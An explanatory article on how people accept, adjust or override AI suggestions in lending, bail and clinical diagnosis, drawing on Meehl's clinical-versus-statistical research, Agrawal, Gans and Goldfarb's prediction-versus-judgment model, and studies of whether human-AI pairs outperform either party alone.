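# How people accept, adjust or reject AI suggestions when making decisions

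## What it means to decide with an AI suggestion

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers a suggestion, which may be a prediction, a recommendation or a draft, and a person, the reviewer, decides whether to accept, change or reject it. Judges read risk scores before they set bail. Loan officers read the estimated chance that an applicant will default, and programmers read code that a language model has written for them. "AI" here ranges from neural networks to checklists that a clerk could score by hand. Institutions often keep a reviewer because they assume a person will catch the system's mistakes and supply what it lacks. This assumption holds in some settings and fails in others.

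### One loan, from data to outcome

A bank that lends to households keeps records of its past loans: the amount, the term, the interest rate, the borrower's age, income and credit score, and whether the borrower repaid. The bank's analysts use these records to fit a statistical model that estimates the chance that a loan will default. When someone applies for a loan, the model estimates her chance of default, say 12%, and a loan officer reads that estimate alongside the application. The officer may also have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks, such as news that the applicant's employer is about to close. The officer then approves or refuses the loan. If the bank lends, it learns over the following years whether the borrower repays.

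*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reproduces this sequence in an experiment. The researchers trained a neural network on most of 255,347 loan records, each with 18 features. Participants, acting as loan officers, read the details of a loan and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to approve it. They then saw the predicted likelihood of repayment and could revise their rating. They lost ten cents if they confidently approved a loan that went bad, or five cents if they had approved it hesitantly. The penalties for refusing a good borrower were the same.

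The experimenters could penalize wrongful refusals because their data included the outcome of every loan, which a real bank's records do not. In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) notes that lenders and bail judges see their mistakes only after a lenient decision. A bank learns when a borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. McKay suggests that this may make decision-makers harsher. It also makes human review hard to evaluate, since there is no outcome to show whether an officer was right to refuse a loan that the model favoured. Even approved loans can provide little evidence. In commercial lending, according to *Managers versus Machines* (2022), defaults are extremely rare and the parties typically renegotiate their agreements one by one.

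### What the reviewer sees and what the reviewer can do

The same model can feed the officer quite different suggestions.

| Form of suggestion | What the loan officer sees | What the officer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "12% chance of default" | Whether 12% is too high for this loan |
| Label | "Moderate risk" | How much risk the label covers, and what to do about it |
| Ranking | "14th of 60 applicants" | How far down the list to lend |
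| Recommended action | "Approve" | Whether to follow the recommendation |
| Draft | A written credit assessment | Whether the text is right, and what to change |

A label gives less information than the probability behind it, because it groups cases with different risks under one name. A recommended action adds someone's view of how much risk is acceptable, which a probability does not include. Bankers who agree that an applicant has a 12% chance of default may still disagree about whether to lend to her.

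Reviewers can accept a suggestion, adjust it, select among several, or reject it. Selecting arises mostly with drafts, where a system can produce five versions as easily as one. Adjusting works well when the suggestion is a number. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company to add a slider to its platform, which let lenders raise or lower a machine-generated credit score based on their own view of the borrower. They gave the slider to a random half of the lenders and left the others with the model's score.

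Rejection is clearest when the system recommends an action, because the final decision either matches the recommendation or departs from it, which is called an override. *The Value of Man in AI Man* studies small-business lending in which an AI model makes recommendations and loan officers make the final decisions. It uses overrides to measure what the officers contribute. Rejection is much less clear when an officer sees only a probability. An officer who refuses an applicant with a predicted 12% chance of default may think the prediction is wrong, or may accept it and consider 12% too high a risk.

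### From no AI at all to an automatic rule

Institutions also choose how much of the decision to hand over. The economist Alex Albright, whose scheme McKay describes, sets out four arrangements in order of increasing reliance on the algorithm:

1. The person decides without any information from an algorithm.
2. The person sees a prediction.
3. The person sees a prediction together with a recommendation.
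4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Cases in the middle of the range are common, although public argument concentrates on the two ends. Adding a recommendation to a prediction can change decisions considerably, as happened in Kentucky's courts. From March 2011, the state scored defendants on twelve questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge added 1. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges saw only the category, then decided whether to require money bail, which a defendant must post to stay out of jail before trial. Between March and June 2011, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of those cases.

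In June 2011 the legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The recommendation therefore covered defendants with 13 points but not those with 14, although the two groups posed nearly the same risk. Albright compared cases on either side of that line before and after the law. Judges became more lenient towards defendants just below it and did not change their treatment of those just above. McKay reports a 50% rise in lenient decisions for defendants just below the line, while Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gives 30–40% for marginal cases. The scoring had not changed, so the judges were not responding to new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges would now take less of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because some of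 it would fall on the legislature. This explanation fits the data, but the comparison shows only that decisions near the line changed, and more leniency is not in itself better or worse judging.

### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

To find out whether a reviewer helps, one has to compare the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with AI. Studies often cover only two of these, and it matters which two. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared algorithmic with human underwriting. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and the gap was in the riskier and more complex ones, where many people would expect an experienced underwriter to be most useful. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the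 algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The two results are compatible because Jansen and colleagues compared the machine with the person, while Lu compared two ways for a person to work with the machine.

Suppose a loan officer working alone decides 70 of 100 applications correctly, and a model working alone decides 80 correctly. Both are right on 60 applications, only the model is right on 20, only the officer is right on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. The officer now reviews the model's recommendations and keeps her own decision wherever the two agree, so her accuracy depends on the 30 applications where they disagree. She gets 90 applications right if she always sides with whichever is correct, 60 if she always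 sides with whichever is wrong, and 80 if she always defers to the model.

Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, which in this example requires a score above 70. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which requires a score above 80. If the officer tosses a coin each time she and the AI disagree, she will be right in about 15 of those 30 cases and score about 75. The bank could then truthfully report that AI had improved her decisions, even though it would have got more of them right by using the AI alone. Complementarity is much harder to achieve, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns, based on earlier experiments, that it does not happen by default when people and AI work together.

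### Relying too much and too little

Researchers call accepting a wrong suggestion over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses these terms in its review of how studies measure the two. A loan officer who approves a loan because the model rated it safe has over-relied if the borrower defaults. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies by rejecting an accurate AI diagnosis. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking. Under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as people discounting an algorithm's forecasts after they have seen it err.

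Researchers count over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. If the person's first answer already matched the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence. The coin-tossing officer, for example, accepts a wrong recommendation in 15 cases. In 5 of them she was right at first and switched, and in the other 10 she and the model were both wrong from the start. A broad definition that includes every accepted wrong recommendation gives 15 cases of over-reliance, while the strict one gives 5. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which definition each study used, and the strict count is possible only if the experimenters collected an answer before showing the advice.

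*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises a more basic objection to the usual definition of over-reliance, which counts any acceptance of a wrong suggestion. On a task where people are right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure of the answer might follow the AI in the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong. By the usual definition the person has over-relied, though nothing available at the time distinguished this case from the others. The paper proposes judging the person's strategy instead. Accepting a recommendation is appropriate when one would expect the AI to outperform the person, and rejecting it is appropriate otherwise. The objection seems right about blame. A count of wrong suggestions accepted is still useful because it adds up the harm that got past the reviewer, but it cannot show that the reviewer was careless.

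*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also criticizes the usual definition because it lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. The paper instead separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell different kinds of cases apart. The coin-tossing officer follows the model in half of the disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. If she followed it more often without getting better at telling the cases apart, her score could rise from 75 to at most 80. She would need to tell them apart better to score higher. If she followed the model in 18 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and in only 4 of the 10 where it is wrong, she would score 84. Telling people to trust the system more or less changes how often they follow it, but may not improve their ability to tell cases apart.

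How much weight a probability deserves depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 12% of the applicants to whom it gives a 12% chance of default will default. Calibration is measured over many cases, so a single default doesn't show that the model is poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model may still not be useful. If 12% of a bank's borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help loan officers decide whom to refuse.

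### Meehl and the comparison of people with formulas

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing human with statistical prediction decades before companies sold AI. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the first such comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied the parole outcomes of 3,000 offenders in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin tested college counsellors against an equation with two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had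 both, plus interviews, personality inventories and an eight-page form about each student. They matched the equation for women and did worse than it for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gathered about 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of a formula or table. In "clinical" prediction a person weighs the evidence mentally, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction a formula or table combines it. The formula did as well as the people or better in every study, including one that Meehl had first scored in the clinicians' favor and that was later corrected.

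Meehl allowed for exceptions, and his example has become the standard one. A formula predicts that a man will probably go to the cinema on a certain evening, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should set the formula aside, because a broken leg makes the trip very unlikely and is too rare for the formula to include. The example is persuasive because it meets three strict conditions: the fact is certain, its effect on the outcome is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for it. An officer's vague unease about an applicant meets none of these conditions, though it may feel much the same to the officer.

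Later research strengthened Meehl's general finding. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, statistically pooled earlier studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it substantially outperformed clinical prediction in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl, using a somewhat different measure for the same project, counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinicians. In most of them the clinicians had more information than the formula, which should have helped. The 8 exceptions had no field or type of expert in common, so they did not show where people might have the advantage.

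Practitioners often replied that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl rejected this answer. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him, so somebody has to decide which method to trust. This argument is hard to fault when the two predictions are separate, but it is a weaker guide to the reviewer's situation. A reviewer who knows which method does better on average still does not know which is right in the case at hand, and one who could tell, even some of the time, might beat both. The reviewer's own opinion is also no longer separate once she has seen the formula's answer. An officer who reads "12%" before opening the file may look harder for the broken leg, or may read everything in the file as support for 12%. In the loan example, the tally of 64, 64 and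 8 compares the officer's 70 with the model's 80, but it cannot show whether she would score 75 or 84 after seeing the model's answer.

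## Separating the prediction from the judgment

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) base their theory of AI on the difference between predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it. They define prediction as using the information you have to produce information you don't have, such as tomorrow's weather or the right label for an image. They use judgment to mean working out what each possible outcome is worth, and so which action to take. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap and leaves judgment to people.

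When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it. Its substitutes, which do the same job, lose value, while its complements, which people use alongside it, gain value. Human prediction is a substitute for machine prediction. The complements are the data used to make a prediction, the judgment that puts a value on outcomes, and the action that follows. A credit analyst who is good at predicting who will default should therefore become less valuable relative to a colleague who knows what a default would cost the bank. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb compares cheaper prediction with the falling cost of arithmetic. People first used computers for accounting, then for images, mail and music, which nobody had thought of as arithmetic.

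### One forecast, two decisions

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates the distinction with card fraud. A bank that knew whether a payment was fraudulent could refuse or approve it without working out exactly how much a mistake would cost. A bank that is unsure needs to know how much it would lose by refusing a legitimate payment and by approving a fraudulent one, as well as how likely fraud is.

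Suppose a system gives a payment a 30% chance of fraud. One merchant loses 10 by blocking a good payment and 40 by missing a fraud. Blocking has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and allowing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 40 = 12, so this merchant should block. More generally, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of fraud is above this threshold:

cost of blocking a good payment ÷ (cost of blocking a good payment + cost of missing a fraud)

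This merchant's threshold is 10/50, or 20%. A second merchant depends on regular customers who may never return after a declined card, so blocking a good payment costs it 30. Its threshold is 30/70, or 43%. Blocking the payment would cost this merchant 21 on average and allowing it would cost 12, so the merchant should allow it.

Both merchants accept the same prediction. If the system recommends "block" and the second merchant's reviewer overrides it, she may still agree with the forecast. Of 100 such payments she allows, about 30 will be fraudulent, and an auditor who looks only at those will count each one as a mistake. But allowing all 100 costs the merchant about 1,200, while blocking them would cost about 2,100.

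The merchants disagree only about payments rated between 20% and 43%. Both would allow a payment rated at 10% and block one rated at 60%. A more informative model rates more payments close to 0% or 100%, so the merchants' different costs affect fewer decisions. The rule also depends on calibration. If only 15% of the payments rated at 30% are really fraudulent, the first merchant should allow them.

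### A safe action, a risky action and a machine

In the 2018 model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always pays S. The risky action pays R if the state of the world is good and r if it is bad, where R > S > r. The two states are equally likely, and the average of R and r is below S, so a person with no further information chooses the safe action. For example, suppose a bank can buy government bonds for a return of 60, or finance a shop for a return of 100 if local trade grows and nothing if it shrinks. The shop returns 50 on average, so the bank buys bonds.

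Suppose the bank now has a machine that reveals the true state with probability e and otherwise reveals nothing. The bank finances the shop when the machine reveals growth and otherwise buys bonds. Its expected payoff becomes S + (e/2)(R − S), which is 70 if the machine reveals the state half the time and 80 if it always does. The whole gain comes from risks that the bank would have refused without the machine. Agrawal and colleagues point out that cheaper prediction may therefore make outcomes more variable while raising their average.

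So far the bank has known what each action would pay. The 2019 chapter drops that assumption, so the decision-maker must spend time finding out. Suppose that in each state the shop is equally likely to return 100 or nothing, and the bank can learn which only through careful thought. The machine is now worthless by itself. The bank may learn that trade will grow, but it still doesn't know what the shop would return in a growing market, so it buys bonds and gets 60. If the bank works out the returns for both states but has no machine, it finances the shop only when the shop pays in both. That happens one time in four, and the bank averages 70. If it also has the machine, it averages 80.

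Thinking takes time, and delay reduces the payoff. If working out the return for one state reduces the final payoff by a fifth, a bank without the machine would average at most 54 by thinking, so it should just buy bonds. With the machine, it can think only about the state that is coming and average 64, so prediction makes judgment worthwhile. This is true only when the loss from thinking is in a middle range. If the loss is more than a quarter of the payoff, the bank shouldn't work out returns even if it has the machine. If the loss is about 6%, the machine adds almost 12 to the bank's payoff. If there is no loss, the machine adds only 10, because the bank can do fairly well without it by thinking through both states in advance.

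### Spotting opportunities and spotting costs

The 2018 paper examines which kind of judgment gains from better prediction. In its setup, the risky action may have a hidden feature that raises or lowers its payoff in the good state. For example, the shop's owner might bring the bank other business, which would raise the return in a growing market from 100 to 150. Or financing the shop might offend an existing client, which would cut the return to 50. Each possibility has a 20% chance in this example.

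Without a machine, the bank would buy bonds anyway, so discovering the offended client doesn't change its decision. Discovering the extra business raises the shop's average return to 75, which is 15 more than the return on bonds. This happens 20% of the time, so the ability to spot such opportunities is worth an average of 3 per decision.

If a machine always reveals the state, the bank finances the shop whenever trade is going to grow. Discovering extra business no longer changes its decision, but discovering the offended client does, because the bank can then switch to bonds and get 60 instead of 50. This happens in 10% of decisions, so the ability to spot hidden costs is worth an average of 1 per decision.

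| Value per decision of being able to spot | No machine | Machine reveals the state half the time | Machine always reveals the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden opportunities | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hidden costs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Judgment has value only when it changes the decision. As prediction improves, the risky action becomes the usual choice, and reviewers are useful when they find reasons against it.

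Cheap prediction therefore makes human judgment more valuable only in some cases, so the popular version of the argument is too simple. A person who is equally good at spotting opportunities and costs contributes 3 before the machine is introduced and 1 afterwards. Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction raises the value of such all-round judgment only if the possible loss (S − r) is more than twice the possible gain (R − S). The shop does not meet this condition, because S − r is 60 and twice R − S is 80. Ordinary lending probably does, because a bad loan can lose the principal while a good one earns only interest.

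In slides for a 2018 workshop, Agrawal and colleagues apply the model to radiology. The safe action is an invasive examination, which settles whether a mass is dangerous, and the risky action is to wait for further symptoms. Better predictions from scans should lead to fewer invasive examinations. The doctor's judgment is then most useful for identifying patients for whom waiting would be unusually harmful, such as those unlikely to come back for a second scan. The 2019 chapter suggests that another doctor later in the process, or a new kind of specialist, could make that judgment instead of the radiologist.

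### Why people leave decisions to the machine

One person usually oversees many decisions. The 2018 paper assumes that the more kinds of case she monitors, the worse she becomes at spotting hidden costs in any of them. Her best plan is to monitor the cases where a hidden feature would matter most and follow the machine's prediction in the rest. She keeps formal authority over every case, but the machine has "real authority" over the ones she doesn't monitor. The paper takes this distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole.

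Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes for 200 flagged payments. She can spend two minutes on each, or spend ten minutes on each of the 40 largest and let the system decide the other 160. Under the second plan, she will miss some errors that she would have caught under the first. She may still do better overall, because two minutes might not be enough to catch anything in the large payments. So even if an auditor finds decisions that human input would have improved, the institution may have been right not to review them. The model also implies that as the environment becomes more complex and cases with large hidden costs become more common, a person should monitor a narrower range of cases and leave more decisions to the machine.

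A reviewer who makes this choice differs from one with automation bias, who believes she is checking. Their records might look identical, since both approve what the system recommends.

The model assumes that whenever people exercise judgment, they get it right, which greatly limits its use for studying whether review helps. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that real judgment is biased, and leave open whether machine prediction would counter the bias or make it worse. The model can explain why review may not be worth a reviewer's time, but not why review would make decisions worse, which Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas give good reason to expect.

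### How separate are they?

The 2018 paper defines judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe in advance, because anything describable might become part of what the machine predicts. Whatever a machine learns to do then counts as prediction, so it is partly true by definition that AI leaves judgment to people.

Machines can learn payoffs from past choices. If the second merchant's reviewer allows payments with up to about a 43% chance of fraud and blocks those above, a system that observes her decisions can infer that blocking a good payment costs about three-quarters as much as missing a fraud. Agrawal and colleagues write that each time a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data, and that with enough data prediction can replace judgment. They expect limits where events are rare, where privacy limits access to data, and where workers have reason to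 sabotage the training of their own replacements. Goldfarb adds in the interview that people's tastes change, and that nobody observes what would have happened under a different choice.

Past choices also reflect more than values. After the legislature set a risk threshold, Kentucky's judges became more lenient towards defendants just below it, although those defendants' risk had not changed. A system trained on decisions made after the law would infer a lower weight for avoiding reoffending than one trained on earlier decisions. If the judges were responding to the blame they might face, neither weight measures the harm to the public.

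Working out a payoff can itself require prediction. The cost of blocking a good payment depends on how many customers leave after a declined card, which the merchant could forecast from its records. AI could therefore predict much of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment. But the merchant cannot determine from data how much weight it should give to the customer's embarrassment beyond the lost sales. People can also learn payoffs by using an AI service, a process modeled in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018).

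Somebody also has to choose what to predict. A bank's model can predict whether a borrower will ever miss a payment or how much money the loan will make. A borrower who pays late but in full, with penalty interest, counts as a failure on the first measure and a success on the second. That choice affects the "12%" that the officer reads. The 2019 chapter acknowledges that the choice of measure affects both predictions and decisions, but leaves it out of its own model. In practice, a vendor often makes this choice. Goldfarb advises organisations to decide which outcomes matter to them before they talk to vendors, because they delegate part of that judgment when they choose one.

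The most serious challenge comes from what AI systems now produce. The 2018 paper called judgment "uniquely human" for the time being, but *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that a model which ranks job applications or drafts a legal brief already supplies competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. It argues that verification, legitimacy and reliable knowledge of where work came from are now the scarce things. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) keeps the distinction between prediction and judgment but adds that plausible text and other work have also become cheaper to produce, which makes evaluation the scarce complement. It also considers what happens when evaluation becomes cheap too.

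These papers are right that reviewers today often receive a recommendation without a separate forecast, but separating the prediction from the judgment still helps them examine the recommendation. Blocking a payment with a 30% chance of fraud makes sense only if missing a fraud costs more than twice as much as blocking a good payment. That ratio may come from the vendor, the training data or the merchant's instructions. It is wrong for the second merchant, even if the recommendation looks competent.

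Goldfarb argues that people also need judgment to decide how much error to tolerate. In an example from the interview, an automatic sprinkler treats umbrellas in the street as a sign of rain, but the umbrellas belong to protesters, so the sprinkler stays off and the plants die. He calls the misreading a failure of prediction, and says people use judgment to decide whether it is worth going outside to look or whether to run the sprinkler regardless. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, responds that a model might already make that judgment. Goldfarb replies that people would still have to decide how to behave wherever the model remained imperfect.

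### The authors' later versions

Goldfarb concedes in the same interview that *Prediction Machines*, the three economists' 2018 book, did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book advised organisations to start by identifying their prediction problems, but he no longer thinks this is how people use AI. The economists' next book, *Power and Prediction*, put more weight on reorganisation. According to The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, that book argues that organisations must change systematically to get the full benefit of AI.

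In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) rebuilt the model around a person who improves a piece of work in rounds. "Opportunity judgment" is the ability to see that something is worth starting or improving, and "payoff judgment" is the ability to know which action suits a given state. A tool such as design software or an AI system replaces some of the effort and skill needed to carry out the work.

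A better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. If a worker finds another improvement with probability γ in each round, and each improvement is worth M after costs, the expected value of the whole process is γM/(1 − γ). That equals M for a worker who finds one 50% of the time and 4M for a worker who finds one 80% of the time, so a tool that raises M from 10 to 15 adds 5 for the first worker and 20 for the second. In the 2018 paper, prediction reduced the value of spotting opportunities because an opportunity there meant a reason to take a risk that the machine might have recommended anyway. In the 2025 paper, an opportunity is another piece of work for the tool to help with.

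A prediction tool makes payoff judgment more valuable only if it improves the final prediction. A more accurate diagnosis helps a doctor who knows how to treat the disease but not one who doesn't, so the tool should be more valuable to a doctor with good payoff judgment. But a doctor with a diagnostic tool also puts less effort into her own diagnosis. If her effort falls so far that she and the tool together are right less often than she was alone, good payoff judgment makes the tool less valuable. The doctor in the model reduces her effort because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses, though her patient may value the accuracy more.

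Few studies measure these skills separately. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which Roldán-Monés (2024) gave an AI tool to randomly chosen contestants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters made clearer arguments with it, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as execution and the other three as judgment. The results fit that interpretation, but the judges were scoring debates and did not set out to measure either skill.

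The 2025 paper also argues that better tools may make full automation less likely, because full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance, and flexible human judgment becomes more valuable as the tools improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that machines face a lasting penalty for being rigid, whereas agents that keep learning increasingly acquire both kinds of judgment. How far automation goes would then depend on how well people can measure and verify what the agents do.

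Goldfarb's more recent work on "O-ring" automation gives a different reason to expect people to remain. When a job's tasks depend on one another and a machine takes over some of them, the worker can concentrate on the rest and get better at them, which raises the standard a machine must meet to take over those too. Seth Benzell, the podcast's other host, doubted that every doctor freed from diagnosis would become better with patients, and Goldfarb accepted that a different kind of medical professional might suit the remaining work better. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) are less reassuring in *Genius on Demand*, which models AI that creates new knowledge. They find that human experts at first move to the questions furthest from what is already known, while routine workers may eventually be displaced entirely if AI becomes nearly as efficient as those experts.

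*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the human contribution as only knowing what to want and being able to verify the result. The second merchant can do the first by telling an AI agent that a blocked good payment costs 30 and a missed fraud costs 40. Verifying the result is harder because, although the frauds that the agent allows will show up as losses, a blocked payment, like a refused loan, usually leaves no record of whether it was good.

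## Testing whether human review improves decisions

A bank that pays loan officers to check its model's recommendations may want to know whether the checking is worth the cost. To find out, it needs to score the officers alone, the model alone, and the officers with the model on the same applications. If the officers review only the applications that are difficult for the model, their score will look poor beside the model's score on all applications.

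Like the coin-tossing officer, people can make better decisions with the model than without it and still do worse than the model alone. A test therefore shows that review helps only if officers with the model make better decisions than the model alone. Comparing officers with and without the model is still useful where law or ethics requires a person to decide, because the bank can then choose only whether to give that person the model.

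Experimenters can measure people's unaided accuracy by asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice, or by giving the advice only to a randomly chosen group. The first method identifies every case in which the person and the AI disagree, but people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### Where the pair gains and loses

Suppose a reviewer keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The accuracy of the pair is then the sum of three terms:

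- the share of cases where both are right
- the share where only the person is right × the rate at which she rejects wrong advice
- the share where only the AI is right × the rate at which she adopts right advice

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally accurate whether she is right or wrong. Suppose also that when they disagree, she rejects 80% of wrong advice and adopts 34% of right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated these average rates from ten datasets.

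| Who is right at first | Share of cases | How often the final answer is right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | Always | 56.0% |
| Only the person | 14% | 80% | 11.2% |
| Only the AI | 24% | 34% | 8.2% |
| Neither | 6% | Never | 0% |

The pair scores 75.4%, which is better than the person and worse than the AI. If she kept rejecting 80% of wrong advice, she would need to adopt more than 53% of right advice for the pair to beat the AI. Trusting the AI more would not be enough, because she would also accept more of its mistakes. If she adopted 53% of right advice, up 19 points, but rejected only 61% of wrong advice, down 19 points, the pair would score about 77%, still below the AI.

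The AI is harder to beat when the person makes more of the same errors. In the earlier loan example, the officer and the model were also right 70% and 80% of the time, but both were wrong on 10% of applications instead of 6%. With the same rates of rejection and adoption, that pair would be right 74.8% of the time. To beat the model at the same rejection rate, the officer would have to adopt more than 60% of right advice.

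Overrides explain the gap between the pair and the AI. In the table, the reviewer correctly overrides the AI in 11.2% of cases and wrongly overrides it in 15.8%, so the pair is right 4.6 percentage points less often than the AI alone. Review could still be worthwhile if the mistakes she corrects are, on average, about 1.4 times as serious as the ones she introduces, though the ratio would have to be higher to justify her time.

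In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) consider a reviewer who never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. They prove that she and the AI together outperform either alone exactly when her right overrides outnumber her wrong ones and her right adoptions outnumber her wrong ones. They applied this result to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

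| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
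| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone in all seven tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone in only three. In the other four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. When the AI contradicted them, radiologists reading knee scans rejected 91% of wrong advice but adopted only 16% of right advice. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions followed such advice more often, rejecting 64% of wrong advice and adopting 77% of right advice.

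The spinal X-ray data violate the formula's assumption that clinicians keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. In 26 of 288 decisions, the clinician changed an answer that the AI had also given. Ten of these changes corrected a mistake and 16 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but the clinicians handled disagreements with the AI so well that the pair still finished far ahead.

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four tasks where the pair failed to beat it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee data fit that description poorly because those radiologists overrode the AI too readily. In five of the seven tasks, the researchers simulated the AI, so its lead over the clinicians may result from the experiment's design.

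### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported all three scores. These yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing the pair's performance with a baseline. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, a g of −0.23 would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

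A person and an AI working together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better in each experiment (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about what the experimenters measured would have done better, on average, to use the better of the two alone. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat inflated, because researchers appeared more likely to publish such gains. The comparison with the better of the two showed no signs of this bias.

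Almost all the variation between results came from real differences between experiments, not from chance, so the averages leave out a lot. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

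Results also reversed according to who was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both parties, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

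Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but part of the reversal would occur even if both groups were equally good at judging advice. If the person in the earlier table had the AI's 80% accuracy and the AI had her 70%, with her rates of rejection and adoption unchanged, the pair would score 80.0%, level with the better party instead of 4.6 points behind it. People who mostly keep their own answers end up close to their own accuracy, which is a good result only if they were more accurate than the AI. This can't explain how the bird-watchers reached 90%. They must have been better at telling right advice from wrong, or their errors must have overlapped less with the AI's.

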